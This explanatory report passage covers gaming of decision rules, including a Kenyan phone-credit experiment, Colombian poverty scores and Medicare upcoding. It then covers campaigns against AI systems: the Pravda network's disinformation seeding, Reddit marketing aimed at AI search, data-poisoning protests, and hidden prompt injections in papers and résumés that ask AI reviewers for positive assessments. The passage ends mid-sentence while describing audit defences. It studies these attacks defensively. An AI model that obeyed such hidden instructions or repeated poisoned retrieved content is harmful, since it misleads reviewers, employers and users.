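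For each prediction, the researchers fitted two rules. One used LASSO, a standard machine-learning method that produces a weighted sum of inputs and drops the least useful ones. The other was strategy-robust and used the cost estimates. Each rule used at most three behaviours, so that participants could read it on a small screen.

In the complex challenges, the researchers then randomly varied which of the two rules set the payment and whether the participant could see it. The secret group knew only what the app was trying to predict and how much they could earn. The public group also saw the formula and a calculator showing what they would earn for any number of calls or texts. Once someone had seen the formula for a prediction, the researchers never gave that person a secret challenge for the same prediction.

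The outcomes included income, performance on an intelligence test, marital status, technical skills and several measures of friendships and phone use. The researchers already had this information from a survey and each participant's first week, so they could calculate how far each payment was from the correct one. The table gives the root mean squared error over all outcomes, with standard errors in brackets.

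| Rule | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 (0.08) | $4.64 (0.17) |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 (0.07) | $4.13 (0.13) |

Compared with the secret standard rules, performance was 23% lower for the public standard rules (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and 9.3% lower for the public strategy-robust rules (standard error 4.2 points). The secret standard rule is the baseline because it is what a lender would be giving up. The public strategy-robust rule performed about 11% worse than its own secret version.

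The researchers calculated that strategy-robust rules removed 59% of the loss caused by disclosure. The standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with the rules removing anywhere from about a fifth of the loss to nearly all of it. On data from control weeks, when nobody had a reason to game the rules, the strategy-robust rules had an error only 2% higher than the standard ones.

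People who could not see the rule were bad at guessing it. Across all the secret challenges, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% in the public challenges. Secrecy therefore worked well in this experiment, but the secret groups had little chance to learn each rule. They faced a new challenge every week, whereas the fraudster with the SIM cards could spend months probing one rule.

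The cost model was much better at choosing a good rule than at predicting how badly a poor one would do. It forecast an error of $7.78 for the public standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. For the public strategy-robust rules, it forecast $4.02, close to the measured $4.13. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and may not need precise cost estimates.

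A small survey of 158 online workers and 13 experts gives some support to this idea. They guessed how Kenyans would respond to each payment, and their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. Even so, a rule based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the forecast improvement from the experimental estimates when predicting income, though it brought no improvement when predicting intelligence. An insurer that cannot run an experiment on hospitals might still gain something by asking experienced coders which diagnoses are easiest to exaggerate.

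### Forecast and measured errors for income

The standard income rule started from 301 shillings, added 0.625 for each call made, subtracted 0.395 for each text sent and added 0.065 for each text received. The strategy-robust rule added 0.542 for each call and subtracted only 0.107 for each text sent. It ignored texts received and instead subtracted 0.121 for each evening text, a number people found harder to change.

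The appendix forecasts how slightly updated versions of these rules would perform, and the main paper reports what happened when participants faced the original versions.

| Rule | Forecast, secret | Forecast, public | Measured, secret | Measured, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.572 | $3.876 | $3.549 | $3.675 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.584 | $3.591 | $3.525 | $3.484 |

In the forecasts, the strategy-robust rule does slightly worse than the standard one when the rules are secret and clearly better when they are public. Its measured error is also $0.19 lower when the rules are public, but each measured figure rests on 74 to 90 weekly observations, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.495). The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about income alone, although its evidence about the average over all outcomes is good.

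Disclosure increased the measured error of the standard income rule by less than 4%, so most of the 23% average loss must come from other outcomes. Several of these outcomes were measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a person had sent in the first week, and are further from what a lender wants to know than income is. A rule for predicting texts naturally relies on texting, which was the easiest behaviour to change.

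### Small stakes, volunteers and simple rules

The stakes were smaller than the advertised 1,000 shillings suggests. Under the standard income rule, 100 extra calls raised a participant's pay by about 63 shillings, or 63 US cents. Based on the study's cost estimates, a typical person would respond to this rule by making about one more call and sending about 11 fewer texts, and would earn about five extra shillings.

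The researchers point out that average payments were similar to typical digital loans in Kenya at the time, about $4.80. But a hospital or a mortgage applicant can gain thousands of dollars from one decision, and would put more effort into gaming it. However, people who risk prosecution for lying might game a system less than the experiment's participants, who could change their phone use without breaking any rule.

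Staff recruited volunteers in public places in Nairobi and through earlier studies. The plan listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, was for roughly 1,200 people. All participants had agreed to let an app monitor their phone, and the weekly message invited them to change their behaviour for money. The analysis leaves out weeks in which a participant did not opt in or upload data. The participants may have been more willing to experiment than ordinary borrowers, or had more free time.

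The researchers also chose outcomes for which the two rules differed substantially. They acknowledge that this favours outcomes sensitive to gaming, so the 23% may be higher than the figure for a typical prediction.

Phone data predicted income poorly to begin with, explaining about 3% of the differences in income between people. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error of about $3.60. The public standard rule had an error of $3.675, so it was probably no more useful than ignoring the phone data. A credit model that predicts well has more accuracy to lose, and its percentage loss could be quite different.

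Each rule was a weighted sum of at most three items. Commercial models can use hundreds of items in complicated combinations, which applicants would find harder to understand and developers would find harder to protect by this method. During the experiment, a server failure also ruined one week of data, a coding mistake ruined one outcome, and the rules in use relied on preliminary cost estimates. The preliminary estimates were a minor problem, since the typical rule still had 90% of the forecast advantage of the final version.

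### Poverty scores in Colombia

Colombia's government used a poverty-scoring system, known by its Spanish acronym SISBEN, to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Officials in each municipality sent interviewers door to door to ask about housing, utilities, education, work and family. A computer program used fixed weights to convert the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and did not learn from data as it operated. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for the insurance.

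In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. If nobody manipulated the scores, the number of people should change smoothly from one score to the next. A sudden drop just above the eligibility cutoff of 47 would suggest that somebody had moved families below it. The central government gave local officials the scoring formula in a presentation and pamphlet sometime after July 1997, so Camacho and Conover could compare the distribution of scores before and after.

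The table gives their estimates of the drop for selected years. The estimates use the same scale as their charts, which show the percentage of people at each score.

| Year of interview | Drop just above 47 |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 |
| 1996 | 0.08 |
| 1997 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

The estimates up to 1997 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. All the later ones are clearly above it.

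To find out at what stage the data had been changed, Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most results matched the official score, and the number of recalculated scores also dropped sharply above 47. In most places, therefore, the false information was in the answers themselves, not in a lower score typed over the real one.

They also searched for families in the same municipality and month with identical results on all four parts of the score, and singled out the places where this happened unusually often. This identified about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

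This pattern points to officials, because families in different neighbourhoods could hardly have coordinated thousands of identical answers, and interviewers could see for themselves what a house was made of. Families could lie too, and some reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview.

Local politicians had a motive because voters wanted the benefits. Before the formula came out, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. Once people understood that they needed a low score, changing the answers became the better way to win votes. In the months before an election, the drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been close, but the same comparison found no such link in other periods. The drop was slightly smaller in municipalities with more newspaper readers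 or many community organisations, though other differences between municipalities could explain this.

Several innocent explanations for the jump at 47 fail. The formula does not cause it, since the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers produce no jump there. Colombia's 1999 recession does not explain it either, because a 2003 national survey that had no effect on anyone's benefits shows a smooth distribution. Municipalities also did not switch to interviewing in poorer neighbourhoods at a time that would explain the jump.

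Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. They leave open how much harm this did, because some beneficiaries may have been poor in ways the score missed. In the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011) describe the change over time as a move from strategic behaviour to corruption.

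The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. It also restricted interviews before elections in some places. Bottia and colleagues still documented manipulation by individuals under the second system. Officials who ran the first system could use the formula because they also controlled the answers. Knowing a bank's published formula would be less useful to loan applicants if the bank checked their income with employers.

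### Diagnosis coding in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers in Medicare Advantage receive more money for each additional qualifying diagnosis. Unlike the Colombian program, where families either qualified or did not, this payment system has no cutoff around which false records would cluster. Analysts instead compare what the government pays these insurers with what the same people would cost in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly.

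The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, published the latest official estimate in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). It put the extra spending at 14%, or a projected $76 billion in 2026. Much of this has nothing to do with false records. People who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even if every diagnosis is correct. This favourable selection alone raises payments by roughly 11%, according to MedPAC's summary of the report (2026).

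According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, payments would be 99% of the cost in traditional Medicare without the two main factors. Favourable selection adds 11 percentage points, and higher coding intensity, which means recording more diagnoses for similar patients, adds 4. Those 4 points correspond to about $22 billion a year, between the $12 billion and $50 billion that earlier studies of upcoding cited.

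Even the $22 billion is not an estimate of fraud, because inventing illnesses is only one way an insurer can raise its coding intensity. It can also pay nurses to search for mild illnesses, or record real ones that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out because their pay doesn't depend on recording them. MedPAC notes that separating all the causes of selection and coding intensity is often impossible with the available data, but argues that the government overpays whatever the cause.

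Insurers dispute the size of the gap. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, which supports Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by leaders of the government agency that runs Medicare. The analysis puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%, which would be about $8 billion to $11 billion on the same spending base. The alliance has an obvious interest in a low figure, but the disagreement within government is real. Becker's, another trade publication, also reports in *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (2026) that the agency's leaders released their own estimates of coding patterns. The total gap also reflects rules that Congress wrote. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* explains that MedPAC's estimate includes bonuses for highly rated plans and higher payment limits in some counties.

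Audits and court settlements give better evidence of who is responsible, though only for the organisations that investigators chose to examine. Federal auditors concluded that a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan had often submitted diagnoses that exaggerated how ill their members were, which led to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

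Health-care providers can have the same incentive when their contracts link their income to the insurer's. Complete Health, a primary care company, agreed to pay $14 million after the Justice Department accused it of submitting false diagnosis codes for three years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*). Monogram Health, a home health company that worked with Cigna and Humana, agreed to pay $2.4 million to settle similar accusations (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*). Both cases were settled without a trial, so they are weaker proof than a judgment would be.

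Patients play little part in any of this. They don't write the codes, and a false diagnosis brings them no payment.

AI tools that draft clinical notes or suggest diagnosis codes could raise coding intensity, either by helping doctors record real illnesses that they used to leave out or by encouraging them to add doubtful ones. MedPAC's comparison would not show which had happened. An auditor would have to check whether the patients had the illnesses, for example by looking for later treatment.

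### Air pollution readings in China

Manipulation in China affected air pollution measurements. Local officials had a reason to report clean air, because pollution reflected badly on their work. Greenstone, He and colleagues found that reported pollution jumped after automatic monitors replaced the older system. Björkegren and colleagues cite this paper as an example of gaming.

The reasoning is similar to that in the Colombian study. Installing a new monitor doesn't make a city's air dirtier, so a jump in reported pollution on that date suggests that the earlier reports were too low. Before blaming officials, researchers must also rule out differences in the equipment and its location. A new monitor beside a busy road would record more pollution than an old one in a park, even if nobody had lied.

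Automation removed the officials' opportunity to edit the numbers, which no decision rule could have done. It works for air pollution because instruments can measure pollution directly, whereas measuring a patient's illness or a family's poverty depends partly on what people report.

### What an experiment and a break in the records can prove

The Kenyan study's main advantage is random assignment. The people who saw the formula were, on average, like those who did not, so the difference in error must come from disclosure or from chance, and the standard errors show how much could be due to chance. The researchers also knew each person's true characteristics, so they could measure how much accuracy the rule lost as well as whether people changed their behaviour. But the experiment cannot show how often real borrowers game their scores, or what they would do after years of practice.

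The Colombian records come from a national programme in which officials took risks to win votes. The drop appeared exactly at the eligibility cutoff, and only after the formula was released, so somebody almost certainly manipulated the scores. The release is the most likely trigger, but it may not have caused the whole drop. The government did not choose at random which towns received the formula first, and families were learning at about the same time that they needed a low score.

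Testing for a break in the scores at the cutoff can also miss much of the manipulation. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 add nothing to the drop at 47, because their false scores are far below the cutoff. Camacho and Conover found those records only because whoever entered them had reused the same answers. An official who understood the test could spread false scores widely enough to leave no visible break.

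Neither study tested the retraining loop in the field. The Kenyan researchers fitted their rules to behaviour from the control weeks and simple challenges, so no rule was trained on data from people gaming an earlier version. They simulated repeated retraining using their cost estimates, assuming that the true labels stayed available. The retrained rule came close to the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, but then its performance began to worsen. For predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than the original rule.

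## Documented campaigns to influence what AI systems learn and read

Governments, companies and protesters publish text on the open web in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Their clearest successes changed what a system looked up while answering a question, not what its model had learned in training. Nearly all the evidence concerns chatbots and AI search. Only two documented cases, hidden instructions in research papers and in job applications, involve systems that help make decisions about people. In both cases there is evidence of attempts, but not that they changed any decisions.

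### Training and retrieval

A language model learns from text that its developer collected before training, much of it from the web. Training sets the model's parameters, which stay fixed until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. A false article in the training data is one document among a great many, and it can't affect anyone until the finished model is in use.

Many chatbots also search the web when they answer, a step called retrieval. The software finds a few pages on the subject and gives their text to the model with the user's question. A false article can affect answers as soon as the search finds it, and it may be one of only two or three sources for an answer.

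An operator can block an unreliable website from retrieval immediately, but removing something a model has learned is much harder. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, describes a full and very expensive retraining as the only fix.

People often mistake evidence that a chatbot retrieved a web page for evidence that it was trained on the page, because the answers look the same to a user. The same page can also reach a model by both routes, and the popular term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) covers both. Coverage of Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, shows how the mistake spreads. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, said the network was infiltrating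 the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported the same audit, but its headline blamed training data. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also attributes the result to training.

Dates often help to tell whether a model learned a false story in training or retrieved it from the web. A model can't have learned a story in training if it first appeared after the developer had finished collecting data. An answer that links to the false page suggests retrieval, though it doesn't rule out training. The best test is to question a model that has no access to the web.

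### Two audits of the Pravda network

Pravda consists of about 150 websites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It is reasonable to infer that the network aims to influence AI systems. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, very few for an operation of this size if it wants human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez also point to a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

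If the campaign works, the Russian government gains. Two audits in early 2025 tested whether chatbots repeated the network's false claims, one by NewsGuard and the other by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false stories | 13 prompts, each entered 32 times |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |

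The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap. Of the 13 prompts that Alyukov and colleagues used, five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda's sites. All 34 chatbot answers that cited Pravda were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones. An audit that used only those two kinds of prompt would produce a higher figure.

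Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring method, and that it counted answers in which a chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. If they are right, NewsGuard's 33% is too high. Their own 5% is also imprecise, because it comes from 13 prompts entered on a single day.

Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support a false claim. About 20 warned that the claim was unverified or associated the site with disinformation, and about ten presented Pravda as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

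When a chatbot repeats a false claim, Pravda may not be the source. Google's Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but almost all the links to Pravda came from Microsoft's Copilot. Since Pravda copies other outlets, Gemini could have retrieved the same claims elsewhere, learned them in training or made an error. Neither audit's headline figure shows which of these happened.

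Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda articles to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They argue that a successful campaign would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. This argument is less convincing than their data, because a campaign that publishes millions of articles should succeed first where it has the least competition, just as a collective's planted signal works best when few ordinary records contain it. Data voids can explain why chatbots cite some of Pravda's articles, but somebody may still have published those articles to influence chatbots.

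### Propaganda in training data

DFRLab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It then tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ended in December 2023, by giving the model the opening of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. If a model with no web access continues a long, distinctive passage almost word for word, the text was very probably in its training data.

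| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine, from the Russian state broadcaster RT | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese PR firms | Pages without the article text | No |
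| English-language Pravda articles | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Not testable, as most are newer than the model's data |

The RT article is good evidence that a piece of propaganda reached a model's training data, but it does little to establish a campaign against AI, since RT may well have written it for human readers. It also doesn't show that ordinary users received false answers. DFRLab chose a model without the later training that chatbots receive, because that training obscures what a model has memorised. The result for Reliable Russian News shows that even thousands of archived pages may have no detectable effect, perhaps because Meta filters its data.

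The number of Pravda articles in the archive grew from 37 to about 40,000 in a year, and DFRLab expects this to skew future models. DFRLab cites Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a large model, but that finding concerned a rare trigger phrase, so it may not apply to news events that many other articles also cover.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about 100 reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. The column draws on reporting by *The Guardian* and by Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute. Cleveland-Stout found that an advertising firm had created the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly $1 million through subcontracts. The column warns that such material becomes part of a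 model's training data, where its source disappears. The reporting supports the claims about money and publication, but the column cites no test of a model, so here too the effect on models remains an inference.

### Commercial manipulation of AI answers

Companies try to get chatbots to recommend their products, a practice marketers call answer engine optimisation. Much of it happens on Reddit, a discussion site and one of the sources chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

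*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit group about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They accused companies that sell these treatments of secretly posting there so that AI search engines would pick up the posts. The sellers would gain customers, some of whom might take a drug because of a chatbot's answer. The moderators are in a good position to recognise spam, but their complaint doesn't establish that any chatbot changed its recommendations.

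Experimental evidence suggests that such posts could work. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an experiment in which snippets of text planted in retrieved pages made AI agents produce spam or scam content "pretty consistently", according to a researcher named Triedman. The experiment tested what an attacker could do through retrieval. It did not test the effect on training or examine whether any company has used the technique.

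According to Reddit's own figures, reported in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Even an honest platform will have trouble deciding what to remove, because a company may also publish accurate product information in the hope that chatbots will use it. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective.

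### Protest groups

The organisers of Poison Fountain, a project that began in 2026, want to damage AI models in general. They write on their website that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". According to Futurism's retelling of a report in The Register, the project supplies faulty code for website owners to hide in their pages, where AI companies' data-collection programs may find it. An unnamed insider told The Register that members work for major US AI companies, and argued that regulation could not stop a technology that had already spread worldwide.

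At the launch, it was unclear how many website owners would take part or how easily AI companies could filter out the code. Laboratory tests suggest the project is unlikely to succeed, since lowering a model's overall accuracy usually requires corrupting a noticeable share of its training data. Like other collectives, the project has a free-rider problem.

Members of another group, the Reddit community r/poisonai, post absurd falsehoods to show how readily AI systems repeat them. The community had 46,000 followers by August 2026. In June 2026, members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance bit him. Search Assist, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, then told users that Trump had died on June 7.

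According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), DuckDuckGo's Search Assist answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, along with an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo confirmed the error, said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and corrected the answer. This is one of the best-verified cases because the company confirmed the error, but the path from the Reddit joke to the WKNA49 article is less certain.

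The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) includes an AI-generated explanation that attributes the false story to "poisoned training or input data". According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist searches the web and writes its answers from the pages it cites, which points clearly to the input. The story was also less than three weeks old when the incident was added to the database. The group therefore fooled a search feature for a short time, and the case provides no evidence that it changed a trained model. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the content was clearly satire.

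### Hidden instructions in research papers

Authors can more directly influence an AI system that evaluates their own work by hiding an instruction in the document, in white or tiny text that a person won't notice but a language model will process. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is a form of evasion rather than data poisoning because it changes an input to an already trained model, so deleting the document ends the effect.

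In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries. The papers were on arXiv, a public website for research that journals have not yet reviewed. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) repeated the search and found 18 such papers, one more than the reporters had. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, two did both, and three gave detailed guidance on which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

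The authors stood to gain a publication, which can affect careers and funding. Anyone can verify that the instructions exist by opening the papers, but their true number and their effect on real reviews are unknown. Lin treats 18 as a minimum, since authors could include an instruction in the version they submit to a journal and leave it out of the public one.

Tests of hidden instructions have given mixed results. Lin cites an experiment in which hidden text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that such instructions strongly raised the scores several models gave to weak papers, but that OpenAI's GPT-5 models were much more resistant. An author who hides an instruction can't know which model a reviewer will use, or whether the reviewer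 will use one at all.

One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a fair trap would not benefit the author. For example, it could tell the model to review a completely different paper. Lin suspects that many authors copied the idea from one another, because the wording is nearly identical across the papers.

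The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, took a similar view in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). They called it misconduct to hide a prompt in order to get a favourable review, even though the conference had forbidden reviewers to use language models for reviews. They compared it to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept bribes. However, they accepted hidden prompts meant only to detect AI use.

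The organisers later used hidden prompts themselves. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that a team led by Nihar Shah put them in every paper submitted to ICML 2026. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced that the conference had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on AI use. These papers were rejected for their authors' conduct as reviewers, not for containing an author's hidden instructions.

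Other institutions have set different rules. Lin reports that 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibit AI in peer review, 32% allow limited use and 22% give no guidance. AAAI, another AI conference, has added an official AI review to each paper's human reviews. The AI review contains no score and people make the final decision, so an author has less to gain by manipulating it.

### Hidden instructions in job applications

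Some job applicants hide instructions in their résumés to influence the language models that employers use for screening. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes an automated search for such instructions in 196,682 real résumés from two datasets. The search flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1% (1.19% in one dataset and 0.91% in the other).

The researchers consider this a conservative minimum because their method misses some cases, but it also raises false alarms. In their validation tests, 86.1% of the résumés it flagged contained a hidden instruction. If that rate held for the full collection, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés would contain one, and missed cases would add to that number.

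This is the closest of the documented campaigns to a high-stakes decision about an individual, because an applicant could gain an interview or a job. But the figures measure how often applicants try it, not whether anyone got an interview as a result. Employers' responses are also harder to observe than conferences', since a company has little reason to announce that it rejected an applicant for cheating.

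A successful hidden instruction could also corrupt an employer's next screening model through the retraining loop. Checking résumés before they reach the model would prevent much of this. The detection method costs about $0.0001 per file, so the whole collection would cost about $20 to scan. Lin suggests that journals use a similar check, comparing the text stored in a document with the text visible on the page.

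## Theory and simulations of audits that resist manipulation

Firms can also leave a model as it is and mislead the officials who check it. A firm that knows which cases an auditor is looking at can make an unfair model appear fair by changing very few answers. Computer scientists have proposed defences such as test cases that the firm doesn't know, audits that hide which answers the auditor reads, and cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use. The evidence for these comes from mathematics and simulations, and most of the defences work only if the firm takes part.

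### How two false answers can hide a gap

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends cases to a model and sees only its decisions, not its formula, code or training data. Suppose a regulator suspects that an insurer's claims model treats rural patients worse than urban ones. The regulator sends the insurer 200 rural and 200 urban claims and compares the acceptance rates. The difference is the demographic parity gap. If the model accepts 75% of the urban claims and 65% of the rural ones, the gap is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The insurer passes if the gap is no larger than the regulator's tolerance.

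Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers a firm must falsify to pass. If the true gap among the audited cases is *d*, the tolerance is *ε* and the smaller group has *n*<sub>min</sub> members, the number of false answers *m* is at least

(*d* − *ε*) × *n*<sub>min</sub>, rounded up.

This is because changing one answer moves a group's acceptance rate by one divided by the size of the group, so no single change can move the gap by more than 1/*n*<sub>min</sub>. With 200 claims in each group, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 false answers, which the insurer can give by accepting two more rural claims. Hiding an excess of 0.10 takes 20 false answers, or only four if 40 of the 400 claims are rural.

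The two-answer case is extreme, because a regulator can't measure a gap that precisely from a sample of 400. When acceptance rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points. A regulator would more realistically look for an excess of 10 points, and hiding that still means falsifying only 5% of the answers.

### Checking some answers in advance

To catch false answers, the auditor can include verification queries, which are cases where it already knows what the model decides. It might have submitted the same claim earlier as an ordinary customer, for example. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching the firm as

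1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *k* is the number of verification queries, *n* is the number of audited cases and *q* is the probability that the firm fails to recognise a verification query. Each query has a probability of *q* × *m*/*n* of exposing a false answer, and the firm escapes only if all *k* of them miss.

With 20 perfectly concealed verification queries (*q* = 1) and two false answers among 400, the probability of detection is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 9.5%. With 20 false answers, it is 64%. By the same formula, an even chance of detection with two false answers would take about 138 verification queries, more than a third of the audit.

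Sometimes the auditor knows the correct decision but not what the model decides for ordinary customers. A wrong answer may then be an honest mistake, so the auditor has to judge whether the firm has given too many wrong answers.

### Why the known cases must stay private

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of test. Suppose doctors working for the regulator have judged 1,000 claims, and the regulator will call the insurer dishonest if its answers differ from theirs on more than 150. To pass the audit, the insurer must now give answers that show a small enough gap and are also close enough to the doctors' judgments.

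If the insurer knows the doctors' judgments, it can always pass by submitting a set of answers that meets both conditions, whatever its real model does. Such a set must exist, because otherwise every plausible set of answers would be unfair and the regulator could have reached its verdict without an audit. A public test dataset therefore gives no protection against a firm willing to lie. The same argument applies to anything else the auditor expects of an honest model, if the firm knows about it.

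If the judgments are private, the insurer's best plan in this analysis is to change only as many of its answers as it needs to look fair. If the doctors accepted very different shares of rural and urban claims, the insurer is easier to catch, because answers that force the shares to be equal will contain many apparent mistakes. If the doctors accepted equal shares, the theorem puts the chance of detection at zero, because moving towards equality takes the insurer no further from the doctors' judgments. The defence is therefore weakest when the correct decisions treat the two groups equally and the model does not, which is the situation a regulator would most want to discover.

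The researchers simulated such audits using models that predicted whether people in US census records had jobs, and models that predicted features such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. The simulated firms used standard methods for making a model fairer, but applied them only to the answers they gave the auditor. The firms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was the model's entire gap.

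The team then increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000 and based the limit on mistakes on the accuracy of the best model they could train. The gap that a firm could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings they plotted, predicting whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. Medical claims are likely to be harder, and the limit would have to allow for disagreement among doctors.

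### Reading answers without revealing which ones

Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit that hides which answers the auditor reads. They cite a Reuters report that Meta ran the same searches as Japanese regulators and deleted the scam advertisements those searches would have found.

Their method uses private information retrieval, a way to read one entry in somebody else's database without the owner learning which entry it was. It relies on a form of encryption that lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Copying the whole database would be simpler and would also hide which entry was read, but the owner would have to disclose everything.

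For example, suppose the insurer holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means "accept", and the regulator wants the third. The regulator encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them. The insurer multiplies each of its answers by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results:

(1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1.

The total is the third answer, still encrypted, and only the regulator has the key. The insurer does the same calculation whichever answer the regulator wants, and it can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1.

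The audit then has four steps:

1. The regulator and the insurer agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 claims.
2. The insurer runs its model on all of them. It sends the regulator a digest, a short code that fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The regulator picks 400 of the claims at random and retrieves the answers privately. It can check that they come from the database that the insurer fixed in step 2.
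4. The regulator calculates the gap and checks its verification queries.

Because the insurer doesn't know which 400 claims count, it has to make its answers look fair across all 2,000. It also needs a safety margin, since the gap in a random sample can be larger than in the full set. Godinot and colleagues prove that a firm will pass with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* if it can falsify

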